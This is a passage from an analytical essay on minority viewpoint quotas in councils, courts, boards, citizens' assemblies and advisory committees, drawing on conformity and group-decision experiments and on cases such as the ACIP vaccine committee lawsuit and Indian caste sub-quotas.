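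The parties had changed, though the wording of the caps had not become any stricter. Suppose ten of the 25 members of the town's smaller party agree with the larger party on most questions. A mayor from the larger party who must appoint someone from the smaller one can choose one of those ten. If the ten then switch parties, everyone left disagrees with the mayor. Something similar happened in the United States over these decades, as conservative southern Democrats became Republicans and liberal northern Republicans disappeared. This change, which political scientists call partisan sorting, made party a better indicator of opinion, so a rule about party worked more like a rule about viewpoints.

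Other explanations fit the data less well. If the Senate had forced presidents to choose genuine opponents, the appointees should have been most opposed to the president's views when the other party controlled the Senate. But a Democratic Senate confirmed conservative Democrats chosen by Reagan and the elder Bush, and Obama appointed real Republicans even when his own party had enough senators to overcome any obstruction. The pattern also didn't change suddenly in about 1998, when an online database made it easy to look up a nominee's donations.

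The study measures membership. Feinstein and Hemel say they cannot tell whether mixed commissions make different or better decisions. They cite an unpublished study by Daniel Ho, which found that party strongly predicted how members of the Federal Communications Commission voted, even among those appointed by presidents of the same party. That suggests minority-party members do vote differently, but the party with the bare majority can still outvote them.

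The data also come from a time when presidents still expected to fill the other party's seats, before the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026. Sorting makes presidents more tempted to leave those seats empty, because the only people who qualify for them are now the president's opponents.

### One judge from the other side

A member who can always be outvoted might still influence colleagues, and American appeals courts are a good place to look for that influence. Each court assigns its judges at random to panels of three, which decide most cases. Some panels consist entirely of judges appointed by presidents of one party, while others are mixed. The comparison between them is useful because the mixture comes from the random draw rather than a quota. If the town's council, split seven to two, drew panels of three by lot, about 58% of them would include somebody from the smaller side, and a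 quota would raise that to 100%.

In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) collected rulings in areas where they expected judges to divide politically, such as sex discrimination, affirmative action and environmental regulation. They classed each ruling as liberal or conservative.

| Presidents who appointed the three judges | Liberal rulings |
|---|---|
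| Three Democrats | 61% |
| Two Democrats, one Republican | 50% |
| One Democrat, two Republicans | 39% |
| Three Republicans | 34% |

Adding one Republican appointee to a panel of Democratic appointees lowered the share of liberal rulings by 11 percentage points, and adding one Democratic appointee to a panel of Republican appointees raised it by five. In both cases, the other two judges could have outvoted the added one.

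These totals alone do not prove that the odd judge out persuaded anyone, because replacing a judge also replaces a vote. Across the whole sample, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. If judges simply voted at those rates without regard to one another, an all-Republican panel would produce a liberal ruling about 32% of the time and a panel with one Democrat about 38%, which is close to the real figures. The same sum predicts a drop of only six or seven points when a Republican joins two Democrats, and the real drop was larger. (The sum is rough, since judges on a panel hear the same case and the averages already include any influence they have on each other.)

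The votes of individual judges are better evidence. Sunstein and colleagues found that on three-judge panels, the party of the president who appointed the other two judges predicted a judge's vote at least as well as the party of the president who appointed that judge. In many areas of law, a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees voted as conservatively as a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees.

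Much of this influence is the majority's effect on the isolated judge, who often joins it instead of dissenting, perhaps because colleagues are persuasive or because writing a dissent is a lot of work for no result. The judge may also agree in exchange for a more moderate opinion. Influence in the other direction is harder to establish. A single judge from the other side may be able to restrain a majority that is about to ignore settled law by threatening to say so in public, but the evidence for this is indirect. Like-minded judges may also talk themselves into a more extreme position when they sit together, and one outsider may be enough to prevent this.

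The effect also disappears on some subjects. In abortion and death penalty cases, judges' votes differed by party, but the party of the other judges on the panel did not affect them, presumably because the judges' convictions were too strong. In criminal appeals and two other areas, party did not predict votes, so mixing the panel by party added no difference of opinion. The study counts liberal rulings, so it cannot show whether mixed panels judged cases more correctly.

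### A third of the seats on a company board

German company law provides a test of guaranteed seats that always fall short of a majority. Many companies must let workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders choose the rest. If the shareholders' members vote together, the workers' members cannot change the outcome.

In August 1994 Germany abolished this requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for those that already existed. Two otherwise similar companies could have different boards for decades because one had registered a little earlier. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used this cut-off in a 2021 study. To avoid simply comparing older firms with younger ones, they also checked for a similar gap among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

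In the study, worker representation had no detectable effect on wages, how wages varied within the company, or labour's share of income. If anything, companies with worker directors had somewhat more capital, whereas critics had long predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim part of the return.

Wages are a hard test of the seats' influence, because German unions and employers settle much of the country's pay in negotiations outside the boardroom, and elected works councils already give employees a say within the company. Worker directors may have used their influence on closures, training or the choice of managers instead. These results also don't show what workers could do with more seats. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the board, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties.

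## Does a required dissenter improve a group's judgement?

None of the field studies could establish whether a quota led to better decisions, because questions such as how many wells a village should build have no known right answer. Since the 1950s, psychologists have given groups problems with known answers in the laboratory and counted how often the groups solve them. Their results give some support to Mill's claim that critics make a majority think harder, but only under conditions he did not mention.

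### One ally

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were his accomplices, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. Without such pressure, people get fewer than 1% of these comparisons wrong. The 123 real subjects repeated the accomplices' mistake 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

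Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. A single opponent hardly affected anyone, three opponents led subjects to err in 31.8% of answers, and 15 opponents produced no more errors than three. But subjects made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the correct answer. A dissenter who chose a line further off than the majority's reduced errors about as much, to 9%.

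The benefit of having an ally disappeared when the ally joined the majority. In one version, the ally switched after six rounds of correct answers, and the subject's errors jumped to about the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, claiming to have an appointment with the dean.

Researchers have replicated Asch's main finding many times. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. On questions of political opinion, 38% of answers followed the group. They cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. All these figures are for a unanimous majority, so they confirm the pressure to conform but don't test whether an ally relieves it. Mallinson and Hatemi, in *The effects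 of information and social conformity on opinion change*, point out that results have been less consistent when the task is more ambiguous than comparing lines.

On the town's council, a quota of one seat would leave its holder alone against eight, like Asch's subject. A quota of two would give each holder an ally, as long as neither joins the majority. Their dissent may also help any of the other seven who privately doubt a proposal, because the council would no longer be unanimous. A councillor who answers to 25 voters is probably harder to embarrass than a student among strangers, though even the lone judge on a mixed panel often joins the other two.

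### A minority that never wavers

After Asch studied how a majority influences one person, Serge Moscovici and two colleagues studied in 1969 how a minority influences a majority. They showed 36 blue slides to groups of six women, two of whom were accomplices. According to the study site tutor2u, the accomplices called every slide green in some groups, and called 24 green and 12 blue in others. The real participants said "green" 8.4% of the time when the accomplices were consistent and 1.3% when they were not, according to the study notes in Coggle's *Moscovici et al 1969 Minority Influence*. Moscovici came to regard consistency as the most important part of a minority's behaviour.

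The effect is small, since the participants resisted a consistent minority about 11 times in 12. Because the slides were blue, it shows that a stubborn minority can pull some people towards a mistake, not that it makes them more accurate. Consistency may also be difficult for a councillor, who sometimes has to give up one position to win another.

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) claimed that a minority can also change what people see. After looking at a coloured slide, people see an afterimage of a different colour on a white screen, and the researchers reported that minority influence shifted the colour of this afterimage. Other researchers could not replicate this. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* used a less ambiguous slide and found shifts whether the source was a minority or a majority, which suggests that people were simply paying closer attention to the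 slide. These results weaken the idea that minorities have a special power over private perception, but don't affect the 1969 count of spoken answers.

### When each member holds part of the evidence

A dissenter might help a group by making it talk longer, even without persuading anyone. Psychologists test this with hidden profiles, problems in which each member has only some of the evidence and the evidence they all have points to a wrong answer.

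In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. In the full file, candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while the other candidates each had four good and six bad.

No student saw the full file. For every candidate except C, all three students saw the four good points, but each saw a different two of the six bad points. For C, all three saw the three bad points and one good point, but each saw a different two of the other six good points. Each student therefore saw three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for every other candidate. They could discover that C was the best only by pooling what they knew.

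The researchers asked each student for a preference before the discussion and used the answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Each group then had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |
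| Everyone has the full file | 19 | 100% |

A student who preferred a different wrong candidate still raised the group's chance of finding the right one from 7% to 26%. This result matters most for a quota, because nobody who designs one can know whether the minority will be right. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. The extra facts included C's good points, which nobody had set out to defend. One group that agreed mentioned no facts, because its members stopped once they saw that their preferences matched. Groups in which all three members disagreed did no better than groups with one dissenter.

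However, the evidence that a mistaken dissenter helps is thin. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Earlier experiments had not found the effect. Stasser and Titus, who introduced this kind of task in 1985, found that groups of four did worse when the researchers tried to split their preferences (12% correct) than when they did not (24%). But at most 15 of their 57 groups held the intended preferences. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (2001), Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship. None of the groups that initially agreed chose the best candidate, and only 5% of those with a lone dissenter did. Half of the groups with three different preferences succeeded, but one member of each necessarily preferred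 the right candidate from the start.

Two features of the 2006 experiment limit how far its results apply to a council. The groups had to decide unanimously, so two students could not outvote the third, whereas seven councillors can outvote two. The students also shared a goal, because they could win a prize only if their group chose correctly. The engineer who knows that the riverbank is soft shares a goal with the rest of the town too, since everyone wants the bridge to stay up. But in the dispute over cameras in the care home, the two sides could share every fact they have and still disagree about privacy.

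### Told to disagree

If disagreement itself helps, a council might, instead of using a quota, appoint one of its members as devil's advocate to argue against whatever the others favour. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real dissent.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others also favoured a low payment. A fourth person either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, so both kinds of dissenter used the same words. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

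Participants may have discounted the devil's advocate because they did not know that person's real opinion. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose opinion was unknown. This time they measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. People did better with the sincere dissenter than with any of the devil's advocates. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

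The same team ran both experiments and measured the ideas of individuals. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that reading a dissenting opinion may not affect people in the same way as arguing with the dissenter in a group.

Assigned dissent may still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocates improved group decisions, although the procedure also makes discussion more orderly, which alone might explain the improvement. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, 25 groups worked on a planning task with one of two methods, neither of which involved sincere dissent. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer than groups that used dialectical inquiry, a debate between opposing plans.

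This is a reason for a quota to give the seat to someone who holds the minority view, and preferably to let others who hold that view choose the person. Someone told to disagree may not stimulate colleagues in the same way, and the same doubt applies to a language model in the role. A friendly outsider of the kind who can win a minority seat in Philadelphia may not disagree at all.

Nemeth's result also raises a problem for quotas in general. The devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position still did worse than the sincere dissenter. Colleagues may likewise discount a councillor's sincere objections if they think she is objecting because that is her seat's purpose.

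### How many members are enough?

The rest of the group also has to listen to the minority member. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter argued in 1977 that members of a very small minority become "tokens", whom the others notice first by their category and judge by its stereotypes. She thought this would happen to men as well as women, in groups where they made up less than roughly 15% of the members. On a nine-seat body, a minority would need two seats to exceed that share. Later writers used the term "critical mass" for the number at which a minority stops being at a disadvantage.

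Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether such a number exists. They randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group discussed how to redistribute money that its members would earn later in the session, and voted by secret ballot. The researchers also randomly assigned each group to decide by majority or unanimity. The table gives the average share of the talking by each woman and each man. An equal share would be 20%.

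| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for about two-thirds of an equal share of the time, and no group voted its lone woman the most influential member. Under unanimity, she spoke almost as much as the men did. Unanimity also helped lone men, who used it to dominate, speaking for 28.9% of the time. Lone men were not silenced under either rule, which counts against Kanter's view that being alone affects both sexes alike.

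There is also no single critical mass in these figures. Under majority rule, the gap was as wide in groups with a female majority of three to two as in groups with one woman. Karpowitz and colleagues think this may be noise, since each combination had only six to ten groups. But the general pattern, that larger numbers help women under majority rule and not under unanimity, held when they controlled for people's opinions about redistribution.

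Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, looked more closely at how this happens. When women were few and the majority ruled, interruptions of their remarks were more often negative than positive, and the women then seemed less influential, both to others and to themselves. When the decision had to be unanimous or there were more women, the interruptions were more often positive. This study belongs to the same research programme, so it is not an independent replication.

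All the participants were white Americans who did not know each other, and the minority was defined by sex, not opinion. If the pattern does carry over, the smaller side's two councillors could expect to speak for about 13 minutes of a 90-minute debate, two-thirds of their equal share of 20. A guaranteed share of speaking time would restore the missing minutes, but it could not make anyone listen. Requiring unanimity might do both, but it would also give the two councillors a veto. The parties in Brussels took 613 days, whereas the experiment's groups talked for 25 minutes on average, so the experiment could not show how much delay a veto can cause.

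### What dissent costs

The disagreeing groups in the pilot experiment took 70% longer than the agreeing ones. That delay is easy to justify if it prevents a bridge from being built on soft ground, but harder to justify when a water main has burst or the choice is trivial.

Conflict does more harm in groups that have to keep working together. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that sincere dissent tends to make such groups less cohesive, and that members may withdraw from the work or from one another. In *Minority dissent and team innovation*, De Dreu and West (2001) found that teams with more minority dissent were more innovative only if their members had a real part in decisions. The study relied on people's ratings of their own teams, so it cannot establish cause and effect. It does suggest that a body that seats dissenters but ignores them could have more conflict without becoming more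 innovative.

The third harm is false balance, which means giving a poorly supported view as much credence as a well-supported one. The pilot experiment could not detect this harm. Whenever two students agreed on a candidate without seeing the full file, they were wrong, so a dissenter could not talk a majority out of the right answer.

A rough calculation shows that a dissenter helps more in a group that is often wrong. Suppose dissent corrects 19% of the decisions in which the majority starts out wrong, the difference between 7% and 26%. Suppose it also spoils 8.4% of those in which the majority starts out right, the rate at which Moscovici's participants called blue slides green. If the majority starts out wrong in 20 of 100 decisions, dissent corrects about four and spoils about seven. If the majority starts out wrong in 50, dissent corrects about ten and spoils about four. The 8.4% comes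 from single answers about colours, so the true point at which dissent starts to do more good than harm could be quite different.

Dissent is therefore most useful when the relevant facts are scattered among the members, the majority is likely to share a blind spot and a mistake would be hard to reverse. It is least useful when everyone has seen the same strong evidence. A quota applies equally in both cases, because it depends on how many people hold a view, not on the evidence for it. A quarter of the town who believed that the river never floods would get the same two seats as a quarter who knew about the soft bank. Two seats in nine at least keep the minority's voice in proportion to its numbers, whereas equal speaking time for each side would not.

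A group can also try to encourage dissent without reserving a seat for it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that even like-minded people might examine more of the evidence if leaders invite other opinions and the group makes a habit of critical discussion. They cite an experiment in which critical norms improved decisions on hidden profiles. This approach is less burdensome than a quota and avoids the suspicion that someone is objecting on command. But the majority can drop the habit when it becomes inconvenient, and the group probably needs it most at those times.

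## Which viewpoints get a seat, and who decides?

Reserving seats for minority opinions requires a list of the opinions that count, which is hard to make. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, about ten times the number of voters in a town of 100 voters. People also change their minds, and no official can check whether they believe what they claim. In practice views cluster, so someone who knows a voter's position on three questions can often guess the other seven, and a handful of categories can be enough. But somebody has to define the categories, and a small change in their boundaries can move seats from one group to another.

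### Nineteen places, three of them for the least concerned

Climate Assembly UK was a citizens' panel that advised Parliament in 2020 on how to reach net zero emissions. It used an attitude quota, a target for how many members of a randomly selected panel hold each opinion. The organisers sent 30,000 invitations, and a computer drew 110 people from those who replied, so that the panel would match the population on age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, urban or rural residence, and concern about climate change.

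| Concern about climate change | Share of the public | Proportional number of places | Actual places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 57.0 | 54 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 36.5 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10.2 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.6 | 3 |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.7 | 1 |

The organisers deliberately gave some extra places to groups that were very small or likely to drop out. They treated the two least concerned groups as one, which made up 14.4% of the public and got 19 places, three more than its share. Within that combined group, the "not very concerned" got nearly six places too many, while the "not at all concerned", who were furthest from the majority, got two or three too few.

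This can happen whenever a quota pools two opinions. People holding either opinion can fill the quota, so the places tend to go to whichever group is easier to recruit, usually the milder one. The shortage also affects discussion. If the assembly sat at tables of eight, three people could sit at no more than three of the 14 tables, and only if each went without an ally, whose presence made such a difference to Asch's subjects.

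Pooling the two groups is sometimes reasonable, though. A group of 5% is entitled to less than half a seat on a nine-seat council, so separate categories would leave the "not at all concerned" with no seat. The distinction between "not very" and "not at all" also depends on one answer to one poll question. The choice should depend on whether the two groups would argue for different things. People who are not very concerned may want slower and cheaper measures, while those who are not at all concerned may reject the target itself. If so, even sixteen members from the first group would not represent the second.

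The poll question also differed from the question before the assembly. People who are very concerned about climate change can disagree as sharply as anyone about whether to tax flights or subsidise heat pumps, and an attitude quota balances only the attitude that was measured.

### Balanced among whom?

The assembly's organisers had an obvious population to copy, but American law is vaguer. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most of the outside committees that advise federal agencies, and requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. It sets no numbers and doesn't specify whose points of view should be balanced.

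Whether a viewpoint is in the minority can depend on which population a panel is meant to represent. Suppose 25 of the town's 100 voters object to cameras in the care home's bedrooms. Twelve of the 100 voters live in the home, and eight of those 12 object. An advisory panel of nine would include two objectors if it matched the town and six if it matched the residents.

A lawsuit has forced a court to decide which viewpoints get a seat on a federal vaccine committee. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and began appointing replacements. The committee recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its recommendations determine which vaccines most private insurers must cover. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, arguing that most of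 the new members lacked the right expertise and shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines.

On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, along with the votes the new committee had taken. His ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), was preliminary, so he had to decide only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win. He thought they were, because at most six of the 15 members seemed to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician. He reasoned that a committee of non-experts does not represent points of view "within the relevant expert community", even if its members are eminent in their own fields.

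The number of seats a dissenting view could claim depends heavily on whose opinions are counted. Suppose that one adult in ten distrusts vaccines but only one vaccine specialist in a hundred does. On a committee of 17, a proportional share would be 1.7 seats if all adults were counted and 0.17 if only specialists were.

Murphy's answer seems right for a technical committee, though incomplete. Under the regulations, such committees should include people with relevant qualifications, and the vaccine committee's charter calls for expertise in vaccines or immunisation. He also had evidence that choosing members had traditionally taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates and a review of each one, while the new appointments took a few months at most. The department did not explain why it skipped the usual steps.

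But the ruling is mainly about competence. The committee's membership plan called for a mix of specialties such as paediatrics, nursing and public health, not a mix of opinions about vaccines. Murphy did not count opinions either, and his reasoning would not help a court decide whether 15 qualified experts who all agreed with one another were fairly balanced.

When he explained why the medical groups could sue, he relied on a different population, the people directly affected by a committee's work. He followed earlier cases holding that the balance requirement exists to give these people some representation on the committee. Doctors are both experts and affected. Parents are affected too, though most are not experts. The regulations ask agencies to consider affected groups as well as expertise, and the membership plan lists "consumer issues" among the perspectives to include, so a seat for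 a parent would fit the rules even if a committee made up mostly of parents would not.

The lawyer Aaron Siri defends the new members in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*. He claims that the old committee cared almost only about promoting vaccines and that some of the replacements also cared about safety, which was "at least some move toward balance". On this view, the expert community was itself unbalanced, and a committee that mirrored it would be too. The argument is serious in principle, because a profession can share a blind spot. But it needs evidence that the old members neglected safety, which was part of their official task, and it does not explain why people without vaccine experience would be the ones to notice the neglect.

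Nobody in the case openly claimed a seat for opponents of vaccination. The government's lawyer told the court that both sides believed in vaccines, so the dispute was not between supporters and opponents.

### Who can enforce a balance?

The government had asked Murphy to suspend only as many members as needed to correct any imbalance he found. He refused because that would have meant choosing the committee by veto. He wrote that a committee can be fairly balanced in many ways, and that choosing one is the agency's job. So he suspended all 13 challenged members, including four whose qualifications he had not faulted, and left it to the department to start again. His decision respected the limits of a judge's role but left the country without a working committee.

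On appeal, government lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that a court could not review the appointments. They did not defend the new members' credentials. They argued that an appointment harms nobody, because the committee only advises and nothing happens until the CDC's director adopts its advice, and that an appointment is not the kind of final decision that courts may review. They also warned that the ruling was a template for "judicial credentialing" of advisers across the government, and complained that Murphy had never identified the standard he used to judge balance.

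*Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) does accept that the law has some force, and names two ways to enforce it. A court can strike down a general policy that excludes a class of people, as when the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its grants from serving as advisers. It can also review a final decision that relied on an unbalanced committee. But if those are the only ways, an official who picks unsuitable members one at a time, without a written policy, can keep the committee running until an agency adopts something it produces. The requirement would then do more to protect people from bad decisions than to protect anyone's place in the discussion.

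The three appeal judges heard the case on 6 October 2026, and some doubted Murphy's order. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm the order was meant to address. Muyskens (2026), in *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, reports that one judge could not tell what authority the order was based on.

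One exchange raised the question of what a viewpoint quota is for. Judge William Kayatta asked the paediatricians' lawyer whether his clients would still be injured if the suspended members met the next day and recommended exactly what the clients wanted. The lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Glasspool Malone, the first of whom is a suspended member, reports the exchange and presents the answer as proof of how far the claim overreaches. But anyone who values a fair hearing for its own sake would have to give the same answer, while someone who values balance only because it improves decisions could wait to see the decision before judging whether there was an injury.

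The court seems not to have ruled yet. Its docket showed no decision on 10 November, according to thevaccinecourt's *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026). By then the CDC had cancelled the committee's October meeting, and its next meetings are scheduled for February 2027. Insurers don't have to cover a new flu vaccine that regulators approved in August, because no committee has recommended it. Older recommendations remain in force.

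Each side blames the other for the delay. Siri points out that Kennedy could have appointed a new committee at any time. The government replies that the plaintiffs' lawyer promised in an interview to challenge further appointments. Kennedy has not seated any replacements, although Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that the CDC has opened nominations.

Even after a clear ruling, the official being advised would still make the first choice of members. Glasspool Malone and Malone (2026) point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the Biden administration replaced the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021, and that a court rejected a claim of imbalance. If every administration can bring in new advisers, a balance requirement may do little more than rule out the worst choices.

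### Viewpoint diversity by department

In April 2025 the Trump administration tried to impose balance on Harvard University, a body it did not appoint, by sending it a list of conditions for keeping federal money. The conditions included an outside audit of each department for "viewpoint diversity". Any department that fell short would have to hire a "critical mass" of new professors to provide it, and any teaching unit that fell short would have to admit students for the same purpose.

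The letter did not define "viewpoint", so it is unclear which disagreements an auditor should consider. An economics department might be divided about minimum wages and unanimous about abortion. An astronomy department presumably doesn't need members who reject basic astronomy, but it might have only one or two Republicans. An auditor could compare the astronomers' politics with those of voters nationally, or assess disagreement within astronomy, which would take an astronomer's expertise.

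The size of the unit matters as much as the population. A university of 1,000 professors could match the country's split on a question quite closely, but a department of six could match it only to the nearest sixth. The department would need at least eight members to cover every combination of views on just three yes-or-no questions.

The same letter told Harvard to hire on merit and to abolish ideological tests in hiring and admissions. It is hard to see how a department could look for people with missing opinions without asking candidates what they think. Defenders of the demand can reply that universities already choose people partly by their views, without admitting it. They can add that advertising for a neglected field, such as military history, widens the range of opinion without a test. That is a good reason for a department to advertise more widely, but it does not justify letting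 an auditor who reports to the government decide when the range is wide enough.

Harvard refused the demand, and the government froze more than $2 billion in grants. In September 2025, federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts violated the university's right to free speech and that the government had not followed legally required procedures. The government appealed that December. As long as the ruling stands, the government cannot withhold those grants because Harvard refused the demand.

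The vaccine case and the Harvard case both involve a government requirement of balance, but the law treats them in nearly opposite ways. Congress can require the government to balance its own advisers, since they speak to the government at its invitation. A private university has the right to decide what its members teach, and the First Amendment protects that right from officials who think the mix of views is wrong.

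### False views and hateful ones

A quota gives seats to a false view as readily as to a true one, so members who believe a river never floods might end up voting on flood defences. The problem is worse when the view is that some other members should not be there. Phillips valued group quotas partly because they show who counts as a full member of society. Reserving a seat for people who deny others that status would give the law's backing to the opposite message.

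One reply is that giving a viewpoint a seat does not endorse it. Elections already put people with false and hateful opinions into parliaments in proportion to their support, and two members in nine cannot do much alone. They may do less harm inside, where colleagues can answer them, than outside, resenting their exclusion. This argument is fairly strong for proportional elections, where the law names no opinion and voters decide what to support. It is weaker for a quota that names specific viewpoints, because someone has to write the hateful opinion into the rules as a category worth protecting.

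Another reply is to exclude plainly false views. But whoever applies that filter can also use it to exclude dissent, and the majority will usually control it. Murphy opened his ruling by observing that history is full of universal truths that later came under scrutiny, then added that science is still the best method available. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that even a mistaken dissenter seemed to help a group find the right answer, so a filter that removed only false views could still make decisions somewhat worse.

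A workable compromise is to reserve seats for minority viewpoints on questions of value but not on questions of fact. If a town is considering a bridge, a panel of engineers can determine whether the riverbank is soft without including someone who has a hunch that it is hard. The town's opinions should be represented when deciding whether the bridge is worth the money. Many disputes involve both kinds of question, and the people in them disagree about which is which. With the hepatitis B vaccine, for example, how well it works is a question of fact, but how far the state should press parents to accept it is a question of value.

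Hateful views do not fit this division, because they are mostly about values. Rules on conduct can deal with part of the problem, for example by removing any member who threatens or abuses colleagues, whatever their views, but they do not exclude a bigot who is polite. People who write a quota that names opinions will sometimes have to exclude one because of its content, and they should admit that this is a moral judgement.

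### Claiming an opinion to get the seat

An opinion is easier to fake than a caste or a party affiliation. A caste certificate takes some trouble to forge, and a party label leaves a public record, although politicians in Washington have changed theirs easily. Suppose 2,000 people volunteer for a citizens' panel like the climate assembly. 1,200 say they are very concerned and compete for 57 places, so each has about a 5% chance. Another 40 say they are not at all concerned and compete for six places, so each has a 15% chance. A very concerned activist could triple her chances by saying she is not at all concerned.

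False answers do the most damage in small categories. Three impostors among 57 people would hardly matter, but with three among six, the quota would look full even though half the people supposed to represent that view actually belonged to the majority.

Organisers can make it harder to fake a viewpoint to get a seat. They can ask about attitudes before volunteers know how the answers will be used, mix the question in with others, or ask several questions whose answers should be consistent. Volunteers also have little to gain from lying, since a seat brings only a few weekends of discussion and one voice among 110. The incentive would be much stronger for a professorship or a seat in a legislature, which offers a career. Voting rules that name no group largely avoid the problem, since people who pretend to support a candidate only help to elect someone they do not want.

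People may also hide their opinions. If people with an unpopular view give pollsters a more acceptable answer, a quota based on that poll will be too small. People who hold the view may also never apply. This may be why the climate assembly had too few members who were not at all concerned about climate change, since people who think a subject is unimportant have little reason to spend their weekends on it. Better poll questions would not fix this, because it can happen even when everyone answers honestly.

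### Quotas inside quotas

Any minority large enough to win a seat probably has a minority of its own. Suppose that of the 25 voters who oppose the cameras, 15 care about privacy and ten fear that the home will use cameras as an excuse to employ fewer carers. Both seats could go to members who talk about privacy. The ten could ask for a sub-quota, a share of the reserved seats, and some of them might then ask for their own.

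India has argued for decades about whether to divide its caste quotas among the groups they cover. The Scheduled Castes include hundreds of castes, and a few better-placed ones have taken a large share of the government jobs and college places reserved for all of them. Punjab began offering half of these jobs first to two of the poorest castes, the Balmikis and the Mazhabi Sikhs. In 2004 India's Supreme Court held that states could not divide the Scheduled Castes, because the constitution treated them as a single class. The court reversed itself in August 2024, by six votes to one. The majority thought that treating unequal castes alike would preserve the inequality among them, while the dissenting judge thought that only Parliament could alter the arrangement.

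Under the court's limits, a state must have data showing that a caste is under-represented, and it may not give the whole quota to one group. In April 2025, Telangana divided its 59 Scheduled Castes into three groups and split their 15% share of public jobs among them: 1% for the most deprived group, 9% for the second and 5% for the best placed. The most deprived group therefore gets one job for every 100 people hired. If the state hires only 20 people, the full 15% share is three jobs, but that group's 1% is a fifth of a job.

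In the legislatures, the dispute is over the new reservation for women, which has no separate share for the other disadvantaged castes, officially called the Other Backward Classes. Supporters of a sub-quota expect that women from richer and better-connected castes will otherwise win most of the reserved seats. But the Other Backward Classes have no reserved seats in the national parliament, so a sub-quota would give their women a guarantee that their men do not have. The 2011 census also counted Scheduled Castes and Tribes but not the other castes, so nobody could use it to calculate the proper size of a sub-quota.

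The number of seats limits how far sub-quotas can divide a minority, though opponents worry that the division will never end and that small groups will spend their energy competing with one another. On a council of nine, the ten voters in the town who worry about staffing are one short of a Droop quota, so their claim to a separate seat is weak, whereas 15 such voters would have had a good one. The larger worry is that the people who divide a minority are often the majority's representatives, and they may do it to help the weakest or to break up a voting bloc. The Indian court's insistence on data is a sensible protection, but data can't show which motive they had.

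### What happens when people change their minds

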